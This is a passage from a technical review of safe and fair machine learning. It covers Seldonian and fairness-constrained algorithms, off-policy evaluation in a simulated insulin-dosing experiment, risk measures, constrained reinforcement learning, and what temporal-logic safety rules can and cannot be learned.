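For large models, the search is often the practical problem. The 2025 paper *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* criticises RobinHood on this point. The paper's data include 320,120 prescription reminders, with 1,578 features per patient and 12 possible sending times. A linear policy for this problem has 18,936 weights, so CMA-ES would have to maintain a covariance matrix with about 359 million entries. The paper's method, GC-PG, uses gradients instead and can learn from small batches of data.

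GC-PG limits the gap in average reward between two groups. At each step, it gives more weight to the rewards of the group that is behind and less to the other's. With several groups, it acts only on the pair with the largest gap. To estimate the reward of actions the old policy didn't take, it starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with the outcomes of actions the old policy did take. In the historical reminder data, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. Unconstrained training raised the estimated rates to 80% and 73%, while GC-PG reached 79% and 75%. The paper gives no RobinHood result on this data set, so the claim about scale is based on the size of the problem, not on a direct comparison.

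Using gradients makes GC-PG less flexible and less certain to satisfy the constraint. It accepts only one form of constraint, whereas RobinHood accepts any formula over its base variables. GC-PG's theorem shows that training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, up to an error from the reward estimates, but not that the policy at that point meets the limit. GC-PG also has no safety test and never returns NSF. The average gap exceeded the tolerance in 6 of the 15 settings in the main comparison, including one where it was 0.058 with a tolerance of 0.03.

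The same experiments suggest that RobinHood's caution comes partly from its barrier. On the Drug data with a tolerance of 0.03, it earned average rewards of 0.12 to 0.20, although choosing among the four actions at random earns about 0.25. With a tolerance of 0.05, its rewards jumped to between 0.45 and 0.52, and with gender as the sensitive attribute they were higher than GC-PG's under all three data-collection policies. This jump would be expected if no policy could pass the barrier at 0.03, because reward would then have had no effect on the search. In that case, a smaller inflation factor might help as much as gradients would.

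RobinHood's average gap also exceeded the tolerance in 5 of the 15 settings, which is hard to reconcile with its guarantee. The paper doesn't report how often RobinHood returned NSF, and the tested version may have lacked the final safety test.

Another approach is to train only a small part of the network under the constraint. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Tutorial J* does this with a network that predicts gender from 23,700 photographs of faces, requiring that accuracy for one gender be at least 0.8 times accuracy for the other. The developers first train the whole network on half the photographs without any constraint. They then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain that layer under the constraint. It turns 256 features into two outputs, so it has 514 of the network's 147,682 parameters. Retraining took less than ten seconds on an ordinary processor, and the model passed the safety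 test.

The proof still requires that the held-out photographs were not used to train the frozen layers. Someone who starts from a pre-trained network therefore needs safety data that its makers did not use. The frozen features must also contain enough information for a fair and accurate model, and the Seldonian Toolkit developers warn that the last layer may sometimes have too few parameters.

For networks that have to learn the constraint throughout, recent work mostly builds on the Lagrangian, as Ramirez and colleagues recommend. Several of them also built Cooper, a library that adds such methods to the widely used deep-learning software PyTorch. The benchmark by Kliachkin and colleagues on US census data includes two variations on the basic scheme. One, an augmented Lagrangian, adds a squared penalty for violations, which dampens the swings across the limit. The other, a switching method,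 does without λ. If the current batch suggests that the model breaks the constraint, the next step reduces the violation, and otherwise it reduces the loss. Both are harder to run on random batches, because a ratio or an absolute value computed on a small batch is a biased estimate of its value on all the data.

None of these methods certifies the model it produces, but any of them could be used for candidate selection, followed by a safety test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* takes this approach for language models with up to three billion parameters, training them with gradients and a cautious estimate of the constraint. The safety test needs only the finished model's outputs, so its proof does not depend on the number of parameters.

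## Constraints on physical harm in sequential decisions

A lender makes one decision about each applicant, but an insulin pump or a robot makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation for the next. In reinforcement learning, the model θ is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The record of one run, such as a day of treatment, is called a history, H.

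It is often hard to blame physical harm on a single action in such a record. Too much insulin at noon may cause no trouble until the middle of the afternoon, and a snack at two o'clock might have prevented it. Thomas and colleagues therefore let the user score whole histories. The user supplies a function r′ that gives each history a number, and −r′(H) measures how undesirable the history was. If θ₀ is the policy that produced the data, the constraint function is

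g(θ) = E[r′(H) | θ₀] − E[r′(H) | θ]

The value of g(θ) is positive when the new policy has a higher expected harm than the old one. The outcome labels described earlier are the simplest case, with r′(H) = −1 for a history that contains harm and 0 for any other. If harm occurs in 4% of histories under the old policy and 3% under the new one, then g(θ) = −0.04 − (−0.03) = −0.01, and the new policy is acceptable.

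The score can be any other computation on the history, including one that checks the order of events or applies a model trained on human judgements.

A constraint that compares the new policy with the old one suits a user who already has a tolerable procedure but doesn't know its exact harm rate. However, it allows the new policy to be as harmful as the old one. If the current treatment leaves a patient with dangerously low blood sugar on one day in ten, a new treatment that does the same will satisfy the constraint. A fixed limit, which the labelling interface also allows, avoids this problem.

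### Estimating harm from another policy's data

To test a loan model, the software runs it on the records of past applicants and counts the errors. As UMass explains, this does not work for a policy, because a different policy would have produced different records. If the old policy gave a small dose at breakfast, the data do not show how that morning would have gone after a large one. Predicting the results of one policy from data collected under another is called off-policy evaluation.

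The standard tool is importance sampling, which reweights the recorded histories so that they represent the new policy:

1. For each step of a history, divide the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action by the probability that the old policy would.
2. Multiply these ratios together to get the history's weight.
3. Multiply the history's score by its weight.
4. Average the weighted scores over all histories.

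Suppose the old policy chooses a high or a low dose with equal probability at each of three meals, and the new policy chooses the high dose 80% of the time. A day with three high doses has a probability of 0.125 under the old policy and 0.512 under the new one, so its weight is 0.512 / 0.125 = 4.096. Suppose also that a quarter of such days end in harm, and that no other days do. About 31 of 1,000 days under the old policy would then be harmful. Counting each as 4.096 days gives about 128 harmful days in 1,000, or 12.8%, which matches the new policy's true rate of 0.512 × 0.25.

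The calculation needs no model of the patient's body, because the chance that the body reacts in a given way to a given dose is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. But the old policy's action probabilities must be recorded, and the old policy must have some chance of taking any action that the new one might take.

The multiplication in step 2 can increase the amount of data the algorithm needs. If the two policies' probabilities differ by up to a factor of 2 at each step, a ten-step history can have a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the range of the measurements, so the data needed for a given margin grows with the square of that range. Weights this large may therefore require 1,024², or about a million, times as much data. With δ = 0.05, bounding a harm rate to within 3.5 percentage points takes about 1,220 histories produced by the new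 policy. With weights up to 1,024, it would take about 1.3 billion.

A bound that uses the observed spread of the weighted scores does better but still performs poorly. Suppose the old policy picks one of two actions at random and the new policy always picks the same one. Only one history in 1,024 matches the new policy, and the rest get a weight of zero. The estimate therefore uses about a thousandth of the data, so it needs about a thousand times as many histories. With 1,000 histories, there is a 38% chance that none match. Every weighted score is then zero, and the t-test breaks down, as it does for any sample without harm. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues avoids this case by discarding histories with zero weight and rejecting a policy if none remain.

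Importance sampling is unbiased, but its typical estimate can be far from the true value. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, simulated a task in which half the histories had 2 steps and half had 80. The worse of two policies earned an average total reward of about 1.4, and its median importance sampling estimate was 0.98. The better policy earned about 39.5, but its median estimate was only 0.010. Nearly all the 80-step histories had tiny weights, so their rewards added almost nothing to the estimate.

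Harm that builds up over long histories would be underestimated in the same way, which is dangerous because the policy would look safer than it is. A bound that is valid for any distribution, such as Hoeffding's, allows for this error by being very wide. The t-test assumes normality, which is least plausible when a few huge weights dominate the average.

A common remedy is weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of histories. This usually reduces the variance but makes the estimate biased. In another of Doroudi and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 histories of 200 steps, ordinary importance sampling ranked a short-sighted policy above a much better one about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling did so about 95% of the time.

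### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested a history-based constraint on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes. People with this condition inject insulin before meals to prevent high blood sugar, but too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma and death. The policy was a simple dose calculator:

dose = (carbohydrates in the meal)/CR + (blood sugar − target)/CF

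A physician adjusts the settings CR and CF for each patient. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CR of 8.5 adds 7.1 units of insulin and a CR of 11 adds 5.5.

The patient was adult#003 in T1DMS, a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. Each history covered one day, with three meals of random size at random times. The experiment assumed that a physician had proposed a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. The old policy drew a new pair of settings from this range every day. The algorithm could replace the range with one of 27 smaller ranges, each a quarter of its area.

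The objective penalised any deviation from a blood sugar of 108 mg/dL, with twice the penalty for values below it. The harm score kept only the penalty for values below 108 mg/dL. The constraint requires at least 95% confidence that the new range does not worsen this score on average. The penalty grows with the square of the deviation, so a minute at 50 mg/dL counts about 53 times as much as a minute at 100. The score differs from time spent hypoglycaemic, which clinicians measure as time below 70 mg/dL.

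This design avoids most of the variance that importance sampling can add. The only random choice in a day is the pair of settings, so each weight is a single ratio instead of a product. The ratio is 4 inside a candidate range and zero outside it. With the correction that Thomas and colleagues use for such cases, the estimate becomes the plain average over the days whose settings fell in the candidate range, which is about 38 of the 150 days for each candidate. They also reduced the noise with predictions from a different simulated patient, although choosing settings directly from those predictions would have caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

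The algorithm had only 27 candidate ranges, so it did not split the data. It tested all of them on the same days and used the union bound to divide δ among the 27 tests and the estimate for the old policy. It then returned the range with the best predicted outcome among those that passed. The algorithm is quasi-Seldonian because its bounds came from Student's t-test.

Thomas and colleagues ran 200 trials for each amount of data and compared the quasi-Seldonian algorithm with a standard one that returned the range with the best predicted outcome. The standard algorithm always changed the treatment, and with little data it often increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data to avoid this in 95% of trials. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to return new ranges with about one month of data and did so in every trial with about five months. It never returned a range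 that increased the prevalence of low blood sugar. For any one amount of data, 200 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above about 1.5% with 95% confidence, well below the permitted 5%.

The standard algorithm's objective already penalised low blood sugar more heavily than high blood sugar. The penalty did not stop the algorithm from causing low blood sugar, because with few days of data its estimate of which range was best could be wrong.

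When the harm score counted only the minutes below 70 mg/dL, the algorithm needed more data, probably because most minutes then scored zero and gave it less to compare. When the constraint instead forbade any increase in time spent above 180 mg/dL, the algorithm correctly returned NSF in all 32 trials, since each of the 27 ranges would have either broken the constraint or worsened the objective. Under the original constraint, time above 180 mg/dL often increased because the constraint did not forbid it. In trials on all ten of the simulator's adults, the failure rate stayed well below 5% for every score.

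The Seldonian Toolkit's *Seldonian reinforcement learning for safe diabetes treatment* repeats the idea with an open-source simulator and lets the user type the constraint. The user enters `J_pi_new_US_[1] >= -5.4`, where the suffix `[1]` selects the harm score instead of the main objective. In 100 trials, the algorithm returned its first solutions with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days, nearly three years, to return one every time. It never violated the constraint, while the unconstrained version sometimes did with up to 100 days of data. The two experiments used different patients, scores and ways of dividing the data, so the gap between five months and three years can't be attributed to any single difference.

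The developers also had to restrict the search. At first, the algorithm could choose a range of any size, and it shrank the range until only a few recorded days that happened to have gone well fell inside. They fixed this by giving every new range a third of the original area. The limit of −5.4 came from 5,000 simulated days under the old policy, and no real patient could supply almost 14 years of data to set it.

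Both experiments are proofs of principle, and the researchers warn against using the results for treatment. The dose calculator ignores insulin still active from earlier injections, and the simulations leave out physical activity. The toolkit's developers picked a patient with relatively stable blood sugar. Many of the 30 patients in their simulator reached physically impossible values within hours under any reasonable settings. A more realistic policy that made a new random choice at every meal would also bring back the product of ratios and the problems it causes.

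### Variance, quantiles and the worst days

A constraint on average harm can still allow days of severe harm. Suppose one policy leaves a patient hypoglycaemic for 1% of every day. Another causes no hypoglycaemia on 95 days in 100 but leaves the patient hypoglycaemic for 20% of each of the other five. Both average 1%, so a limit on the average allows both or excludes both. A user who wants to exclude only the second policy could limit the variance, a quantile or the CVaR, which here is the average over the worst 5% of days. The CVaR is 1% for the first policy and 20% for the second.

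Universal Off-Policy Evaluation makes such limits possible with data from an old policy. Ordinary importance sampling corrects only the average. Chandak and colleagues apply the same weights to the whole distribution of outcomes. If Gᵢ is the score of history i and ρᵢ its weight, they estimate the probability that a new history scores at most ν by

F̂(ν) = (1/n) Σ ρᵢ·1(Gᵢ ≤ ν)

For each ν, this is a weighted average, so it has an unbiased estimate and a confidence interval even when the variance or CVaR computed from it is biased. Intervals at a few points give a band around the entire curve, as described earlier. A designer could then offer the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR as base variables that share one δ.

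The bounds loosen most for statistics that depend on extreme outcomes. Suppose the band for the second policy has a margin of two percentage points everywhere. The true curve could then include 2% of days on which the patient is hypoglycaemic all day. This raises the upper bound on the mean from 1% to 3%. But those days make up two-fifths of the worst 5%, so the upper bound on CVaR rises from 20% to 52%. In Chandak and colleagues' experiments, which included a diabetes simulator, bounds on the variance and CVaR also took more data to tighten than bounds on the median.

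The method has all the drawbacks of importance sampling. It needs the old policy's action probabilities and enough overlap between the policies, and its variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Chandak and colleagues also offer bounds from bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times. These bounds are much tighter but only approximate, and each statistic needs its own calculation.

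A patient's body may also change after the data collection ends. If the user can assume that the distribution shifts by at most ε at any point, widening the band by ε on each side keeps it valid. In the example, a shift of two points would weaken the CVaR bound as much as the sampling error did. Chandak and colleagues evaluate given policies and leave the search for better ones to future work. Their method could therefore serve as a safety test, but a designer would still have to build a way to select candidate policies.

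### Average harm, every episode and harm during learning

Most research on safe reinforcement learning represents harm as a cost in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which also specifies the task's states, available actions, transition probabilities and reward. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most κ. A CMDP does not specify how confident the user must be that a policy learned from data meets this limit. A behavioural constraint adds that requirement, with g(θ) equal to the expected total cost minus κ.

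Many versions discount later costs by a factor γ per step, which changes what κ means. With γ = 0.99, an injury at step 200 counts 13% as much as an immediate one. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead sums undiscounted costs over a fixed number of steps, so a user can read the limit as a number of violations per run.

The limit applies to an average. A user who labels a history as bad if any harm occurs in it can limit the share of bad histories, which is closer to what people mean by safety. But no statistical test on a finite data set can certify that this share is zero.

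Methods for state-wise safety aim at that stronger goal. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a state feasible if some policy could avoid every future violation from there. If the policy controls only insulin, a patient who has just injected far too much is in an infeasible state even while their blood sugar is normal, because the policy cannot remove the insulin. The method learns from past data which states are feasible. It trains the policy to increase reward in those states and to reduce future violations elsewhere. The user doesn't have to choose a weight that trades reward against violations.

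*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) requires an expected cost of exactly zero. Because costs are never negative, violations must have probability zero. The method starts with all the states that are safe now. It removes any state in which no action is certain to keep the system in the set, then repeats this on the smaller set. After k rounds, the remaining states are those from which some policy can stay safe for k more steps. When the policy runs, the method computes a learned safety score for each proposed action, and a fallback picks another action if the score is too low.

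If the task is known exactly, the shrinking set converges to the states from which permanent safety is possible. For recorded data, Wang and Zhang's proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires that the old policy took safe actions often enough and that the learned estimates have small errors everywhere. A user can't easily check the last condition, and the theorem has no δ that the user can set.

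Both 2026 methods were tested on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded driving and robot control data. Keswani and colleagues report that their method met the cost limit on every task they evaluated. Wang and Zhang report the same for 17 tasks, with the lowest average cost of the methods compared. These results concern average costs, and a policy can meet an average limit while causing harm in some episodes.

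These methods cannot directly use the safety test from the diabetes experiment, because offline safe reinforcement learning usually assumes that the data come from an unknown policy, so the action probabilities needed for the importance weights are missing. The methods instead rely on learned estimates of reward and harm. These estimates let them handle long histories but provide no confidence bound on the policy they return. A Seldonian designer would have to persuade whoever collects the data to record the action probabilities, or test the finished policy in new trials.

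The behavioural constraint covers only the policy that the algorithm returns, so safety during learning is a separate requirement. An algorithm that learns by acting has to try actions whose effects it does not know, and some may cause harm. Offline learning avoids further experiments, but someone still has to collect the data. In the diabetes experiment, the settings had to vary from day to day so that the algorithm could evaluate alternatives, and the physician's range included settings that caused frequent hypoglycaemia. The constraint did not protect the patient while these data were being collected.

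The constraint also covers only one run. If a clinic used new data to update a patient's settings every month with δ = 0.05, the chance of at least one harmful change in a year could be as high as 60%. Limiting that chance to 5% would require a δ of about 0.004 each month. Each update also uses the current policy as its baseline, so after one harmful change, the next month's policy could pass the test with the same higher level of harm.

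## Constraints on the order and timing of events

Harm scores assign a number to each history, but many safety rules concern the order of events. For example, a hospital delivery robot might have two rules: never enter a room while a person is inside, and eventually stop after an alarm. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such rules. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer systems, and researchers now also use it to set goals for reinforcement learning.

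A formula starts from propositions, which are true or false at each time step, such as "person" (a person is inside) or "alarm". The user joins them with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→), and adds temporal operators:

- G a (always): a is true now and at every later step.
- F a (eventually): a is true now or at some later step.
- a U b (until): a stays true until b becomes true, and b does become true at some point.
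- X a (next): a is true at the next step.

A formula is true or false of an infinite run, but any record of a robot is finite, so only some formulas can be settled from a record.

| Formula | Rule | Can a finite record prove it was kept? | Can it prove it was broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬(enter ∧ person) | Never enter while a person is inside | No | Yes |
| G (alarm → F stop) | After every alarm, eventually stop | No | No |
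| ¬enter U clear | Stay out until staff declare the room clear | Yes | Only if the robot enters early |
| G F charge | Keep returning to the charger forever | No | No |
| alarm → (stop ∨ X stop) | If an alarm sounds at the first step, stop by the second | Yes | Yes |

A limit on average harm can accept a policy that breaks a timing rule and reject one that obeys it. Suppose a robot must stop after an alarm, which sounds at the start of every 500-step run, and the user counts each step before it stops as one unit of harm. Policy A always stops after 10 steps, so its average harm is 10. Policy B stops at once in 99% of runs and never stops in the rest, so its average harm is 5. A limit of 8 would accept B and reject A, although only A obeys the rule.

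A user could instead write a program that scores each history by the order of its events. The user would then have to decide how the program should treat cases such as an alarm that sounds three steps before the recording ends.

### Turning a formula into an automaton

With LTL, software generates the checking program by translating the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that reads the propositions step by step. Three states are enough for the robot's two rules. The automaton starts in "nothing pending", moves to "alarm pending" when an alarm sounds, and returns when the robot stops. If the robot enters an occupied room, the automaton moves to "rule broken" and stays there. A run satisfies both rules exactly when the automaton is in "nothing pending" infinitely often.

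The learning algorithm then treats each pair of an environment state and an automaton state as a single state. If the hospital has 500 states and the automaton has three, the combined system, called the product, has 1,500. The automaton state gives the policy the memory it needs, so in the same corridor the robot can keep going if no alarm is pending and stop if one is. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) explain in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* that the algorithm can build the product as it goes, without knowing the environment's probabilities, by updating the automaton after each observed step.

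If the robot is rewarded whenever the automaton is in a good state, an ordinary learning algorithm may choose behavior that is less likely to satisfy the constraint, because such algorithms usually discount later rewards. Suppose the robot must eventually reach its charger. One route takes 5 steps but leaves the robot stuck for good 10% of the time. The other takes 200 steps but always works. With a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor γ of 0.99 per step, the risky route is worth 0.86 and the reliable one 0.13. The reliable route has the higher value only if γ is above about 0.9995, and a slower reliable route would need an even higher γ.

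Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward, even one that depends on the whole history, works for all transition probabilities. Under some, the policy with the highest reward is not the one most likely to reach the goal. Several published translations preserve the best policy if the discount factor γ is high enough, but how high depends on probabilities that the user doesn't know.

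Long-run average rewards avoid discounting but need memory to express some constraints. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current move, a car that refuels once and then stays away earns the same long-run average reward as one that never refuels. A reward machine, which adds a memory of past events to the reward, can count the visits. The paper proves that reward machines can represent every LTL formula. Even so, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reward that leads to the best policy for a formula as a crucial obstacle.

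### Which formulas a finite sample can settle

The usual goal in this field is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. This guarantee requires more than a behavioural constraint does, because the policy must be nearly optimal and the algorithm can't return NSF.

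Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H steps always determine whether it is true. Only the last formula in the table is finitary, and neither of the robot's rules is learnable in this sense.

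Two robots with faulty brakes show why. Each has two brake commands, and the goal is to stop eventually. On the first robot, each use of command 1 stops the robot with probability p, and each use of command 2 jams the brakes permanently with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can try again. On the second robot, the commands are swapped. Repeating the right command eventually stops the robot with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one eventually jams its brakes with probability 1.

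Until the algorithm has seen a stop or a jam, the two robots produce identical data, so it can only guess. The chance of seeing neither in N attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong for at least one of the robots at least half the time. Keeping the failure probability at or below δ therefore requires

½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, the algorithm needs at least 230 attempts if p is 0.01, about 2,300 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. No sample size chosen in advance is therefore large enough for every p. The bound holds even if the algorithm has a simulator that can start from any state.

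Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary. For each such formula, some pattern of events can repeat any number of times and still end in either success or failure. For example, a robot may return to its charger a thousand times and then never again. They build a pair of environments around that pattern, so that satisfying the formula depends on picking the right command. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001.

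Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for "always" rules. They attribute it to a lack of robustness, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in one probability can turn a perfect policy into one that is certain to fail. For example, a fault with a one-in-a-billion chance per step is negligible over a short run but certain to occur eventually. Discounted rewards don't have this sensitivity, which is why they can be learned from a finite sample.

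Allowing the algorithm to return NSF would not make the robot's "never" rule workable. Suppose the user requires a 90% chance that the robot never breaks the rule over unlimited time. Any finite data set produced by a perfect robot is almost as likely to be produced by a robot with a tiny chance of a violation at every step, which will eventually break the rule. Without other knowledge of the robot, a Seldonian algorithm would therefore have to return NSF for the perfect robot with probability at least 1 − δ, however much data it had.

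### When the environment is known

If the designer has an exact model of the environment, the algorithm needs no data, but the computation can still be infeasible. In reactive synthesis, software takes a formula and builds a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. The classical method translates the formula into an automaton and solves a game between the controller and the environment.

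Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that this problem is 2EXP-hard, as *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes, so in the worst case the time needed is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One doubly exponential function, 2 to the power 2ⁿ, is about 4.3 billion for n = 5 and has 309 digits for n = 10. The problem is no easier in random environments with known probabilities, for which *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) cites a matching doubly exponential bound.

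Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar proposed a restricted language in 2006, called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Users can set initial conditions and rules that hold at every step. They can also state one implication of this form:

(G F e₁ ∧ … ∧ G F eₙ) → (G F s₁ ∧ … ∧ G F sₘ)

If the environment makes each assumption true infinitely often, the controller must make each guarantee true infinitely often. According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), the running time of synthesis grows with the number of assumptions times the number of guarantees times |Σ|², where |Σ| is the number of states, or combinations of values that the variables can take. The time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of variables. With two assumptions, three guarantees and 10 yes-or-no variables, the product is about 6.3 million. With 20 variables,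 it is about 6.6 trillion.

Both of the robot's rules can be written in GR(1). The "never" rule applies at every step. For the alarm rule, the user adds a variable "pending", which works like the automaton state above, and requires G F ¬pending. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language based on GR(1), reports that the fragment covers most of the well-known LTL specification patterns.

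The restriction to one implication matters when the user wants two separate requirements. Suppose the robot must keep cleaning the ward if visitors keep leaving, and must keep recharging if the charger keeps becoming free. A single implication puts both conditions before the arrow and both requirements after it. If the charger breaks and is never free again, the robot no longer has to clean, even if visitors keep leaving.

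Synthesis from a specification that goes slightly beyond GR(1) can require less computation than synthesis from general LTL. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) presents a method that handles both GR(1) and LTL and scales well when only a few parts of the specification fall outside GR(1).

GR(1) does not help with the learning problem, however, because its "always" and "infinitely often" rules are not finitary. Yang and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies when the probabilities are unknown. Finitary formulas can be learned from a finite sample, but they can be very long. In plain LTL, for example, "a holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms joined by "and".

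### What each way round gives up

The simplest way to make a rule learnable is to limit its duration. For example, the user could run the robot for 1,010 steps and require it to stop within 10 steps of every alarm in the first 1,000. Every run then either passes or fails, so the user can label it and apply an ordinary safety test. If 299 new runs all pass, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs fail.

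Learning a good policy takes more data when the horizon is longer. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives a sample size of roughly SAH³/ε² for tasks with S states, A actions and H steps, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the data by a thousand. Testing a new policy on an old policy's records also becomes harder, because each step multiplies the importance weight by another factor.

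A specification with a time limit guarantees nothing about what happens afterwards. A robot that fails in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent runs. A time limit can also erase the difference between temporal operators. Alur, Bastani and colleagues point out that in LTLf, the most popular logic for finite runs, G F p and F G p both mean that p holds at the last step, so a robot can satisfy "keep returning to the charger" by visiting it once, at that step.

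Discounted LTL keeps LTL's operators and has no time limit, but replaces true and false with a value between 0 and 1. If p first becomes true at step n, "eventually p" is worth γⁿ. If p first fails at step n, "always p" is worth 1 − γⁿ. Alur and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn such formulas with a PAC guarantee without knowing anything about the transition probabilities.

This works because events in the distant future hardly count. With γ = 0.99, a robot that first enters an occupied room after 500 steps scores 0.993 for "never enter", almost as much as one that never does. If a brake command has a one-in-a-million chance per step of jamming the brakes, using it lowers the expected value of "never jam" by only 0.0001. The algorithm no longer needs to find out which command is faulty, even though the user may have wanted to know that.

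Discounting can also hide a contradiction. For example, no run satisfies "always stay in the room and eventually leave it". The discounted version takes the smaller of the two conditions' values, so with γ = 0.99 the best policy stays for 69 steps, then leaves and scores 0.5. A user who wrote the contradiction by mistake would get this policy and score instead of an error.

The user also has to choose the discount factor γ. If the formula's operators have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory, and nobody knows whether an algorithm can always compute it, even when the environment is known. If they all share one factor, Alur and colleagues can translate the formula into a reward machine, and finite memory is enough.

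A third option is to keep LTL as it is and accept a weaker guarantee. The 2024 paper on average rewards proves that an algorithm can learn the best policy for any LTL formula in the limit, but the user never knows how close the current policy is to the best one. Yang and colleagues also describe a best-effort method that returns a policy after a fixed time, with a bound on its distance from the best. The bound can be 1, which guarantees nothing, and in that case the result is no more informative than an NSF.

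Work from 2026 still focuses on the basic case of reaching a goal. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) aims for optimality in the limit. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) uses an additional quantity, expected conditional distance, and *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) restricts the environment.

Perez and colleagues keep both LTL and the PAC guarantee by assuming that the user knows how soon the environment's long-run behaviour becomes visible. Every run of a fixed policy eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. Under any policy that depends only on the current state, a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state in such a set twice within T steps, where T is the ε-recurrence time. For the robots with faulty brakes, a smaller p means a larger T, so the sample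 size can now depend on p, which caused the earlier problem, through T.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, works in rounds:

1. Treat any action that has been tried fewer than k times in a state as if it led to certain success.
2. Compute the best policy for this optimistic model.
3. Run the policy for T steps and update the counts.
4. Stop when the policy can reach only well-tested states and actions within T steps.

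The optimism in step 1 makes the robot explore. For a suitable k, the returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the sample size is polynomial in T and the other parameters.

A polynomial number of trials can still be large. Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid with one trap, where the goal was to keep visiting two cells. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, the formula for k requires about 71 million trials of each action in each state, and guarantees a success probability only within 30 percentage points of the best. The run took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so they suspect that k is much larger than necessary.

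Few users would know T, so Perez and colleagues also bound it using p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability. On the grid, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while T is actually 19. Knowing p_min is therefore enough for a guarantee in principle, but a bound this loose would be useless in practice.

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, make better use of p_min. They first learn which transitions are possible, so that they can reduce any LTL formula to reaching some states while avoiding others. They then bound the regret, which is the total shortfall in success probability over all K episodes. It grows with √K, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves the average shortfall, and the user can stop when the average is small enough. On a grid task, their method converged in fewer episodes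 than ω-PAC. But the robot learns by acting, so it may break the rule many times before the average becomes small.

Like those of a quasi-Seldonian algorithm, these guarantees depend on an assumption that may be false. Setting p_min to 0.001 means assuming that every fault has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring whenever the robot takes the action that can cause it. If a door sensor fails once in a million readings, the algorithm may never observe the failure. It would then return a policy with the usual guarantee, and the user would have no sign that the guarantee was void.

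## Constraints given in ordinary language or by human judgement

A user has to learn a formal language to state a temporal rule, and many harms have no obvious formula in any formal language. For example, a hospital may want its chatbot never to encourage self-harm, but no designer has a base variable for that. In UMass' *AI Safety*, the Seldonian researchers hope for interfaces that let users define undesirable behaviour by text, speech or conversation.

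Language models have made such interfaces more plausible. A model can translate the user's sentence into a formula. Developers can also use people's judgements to train a cost model that scores outputs, or use written rules to guide training or to instruct another model that acts as a judge. In every case the software enforces a substitute for what the user meant, and any guarantee covers only the substitute.

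### Translating a sentence into a formula

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that accepts instructions for a robot in English. A language model translates the instruction into a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). Fixed grammatical rules turn the formula back into English, and the user confirms that it says what they meant. The system then builds a controller.

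Translation was the weak step. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the right formula for only 48% of the robot instructions. When the translation was right and the formula was supported, the software found a controller 97% of the time, and every controller satisfied its formula.

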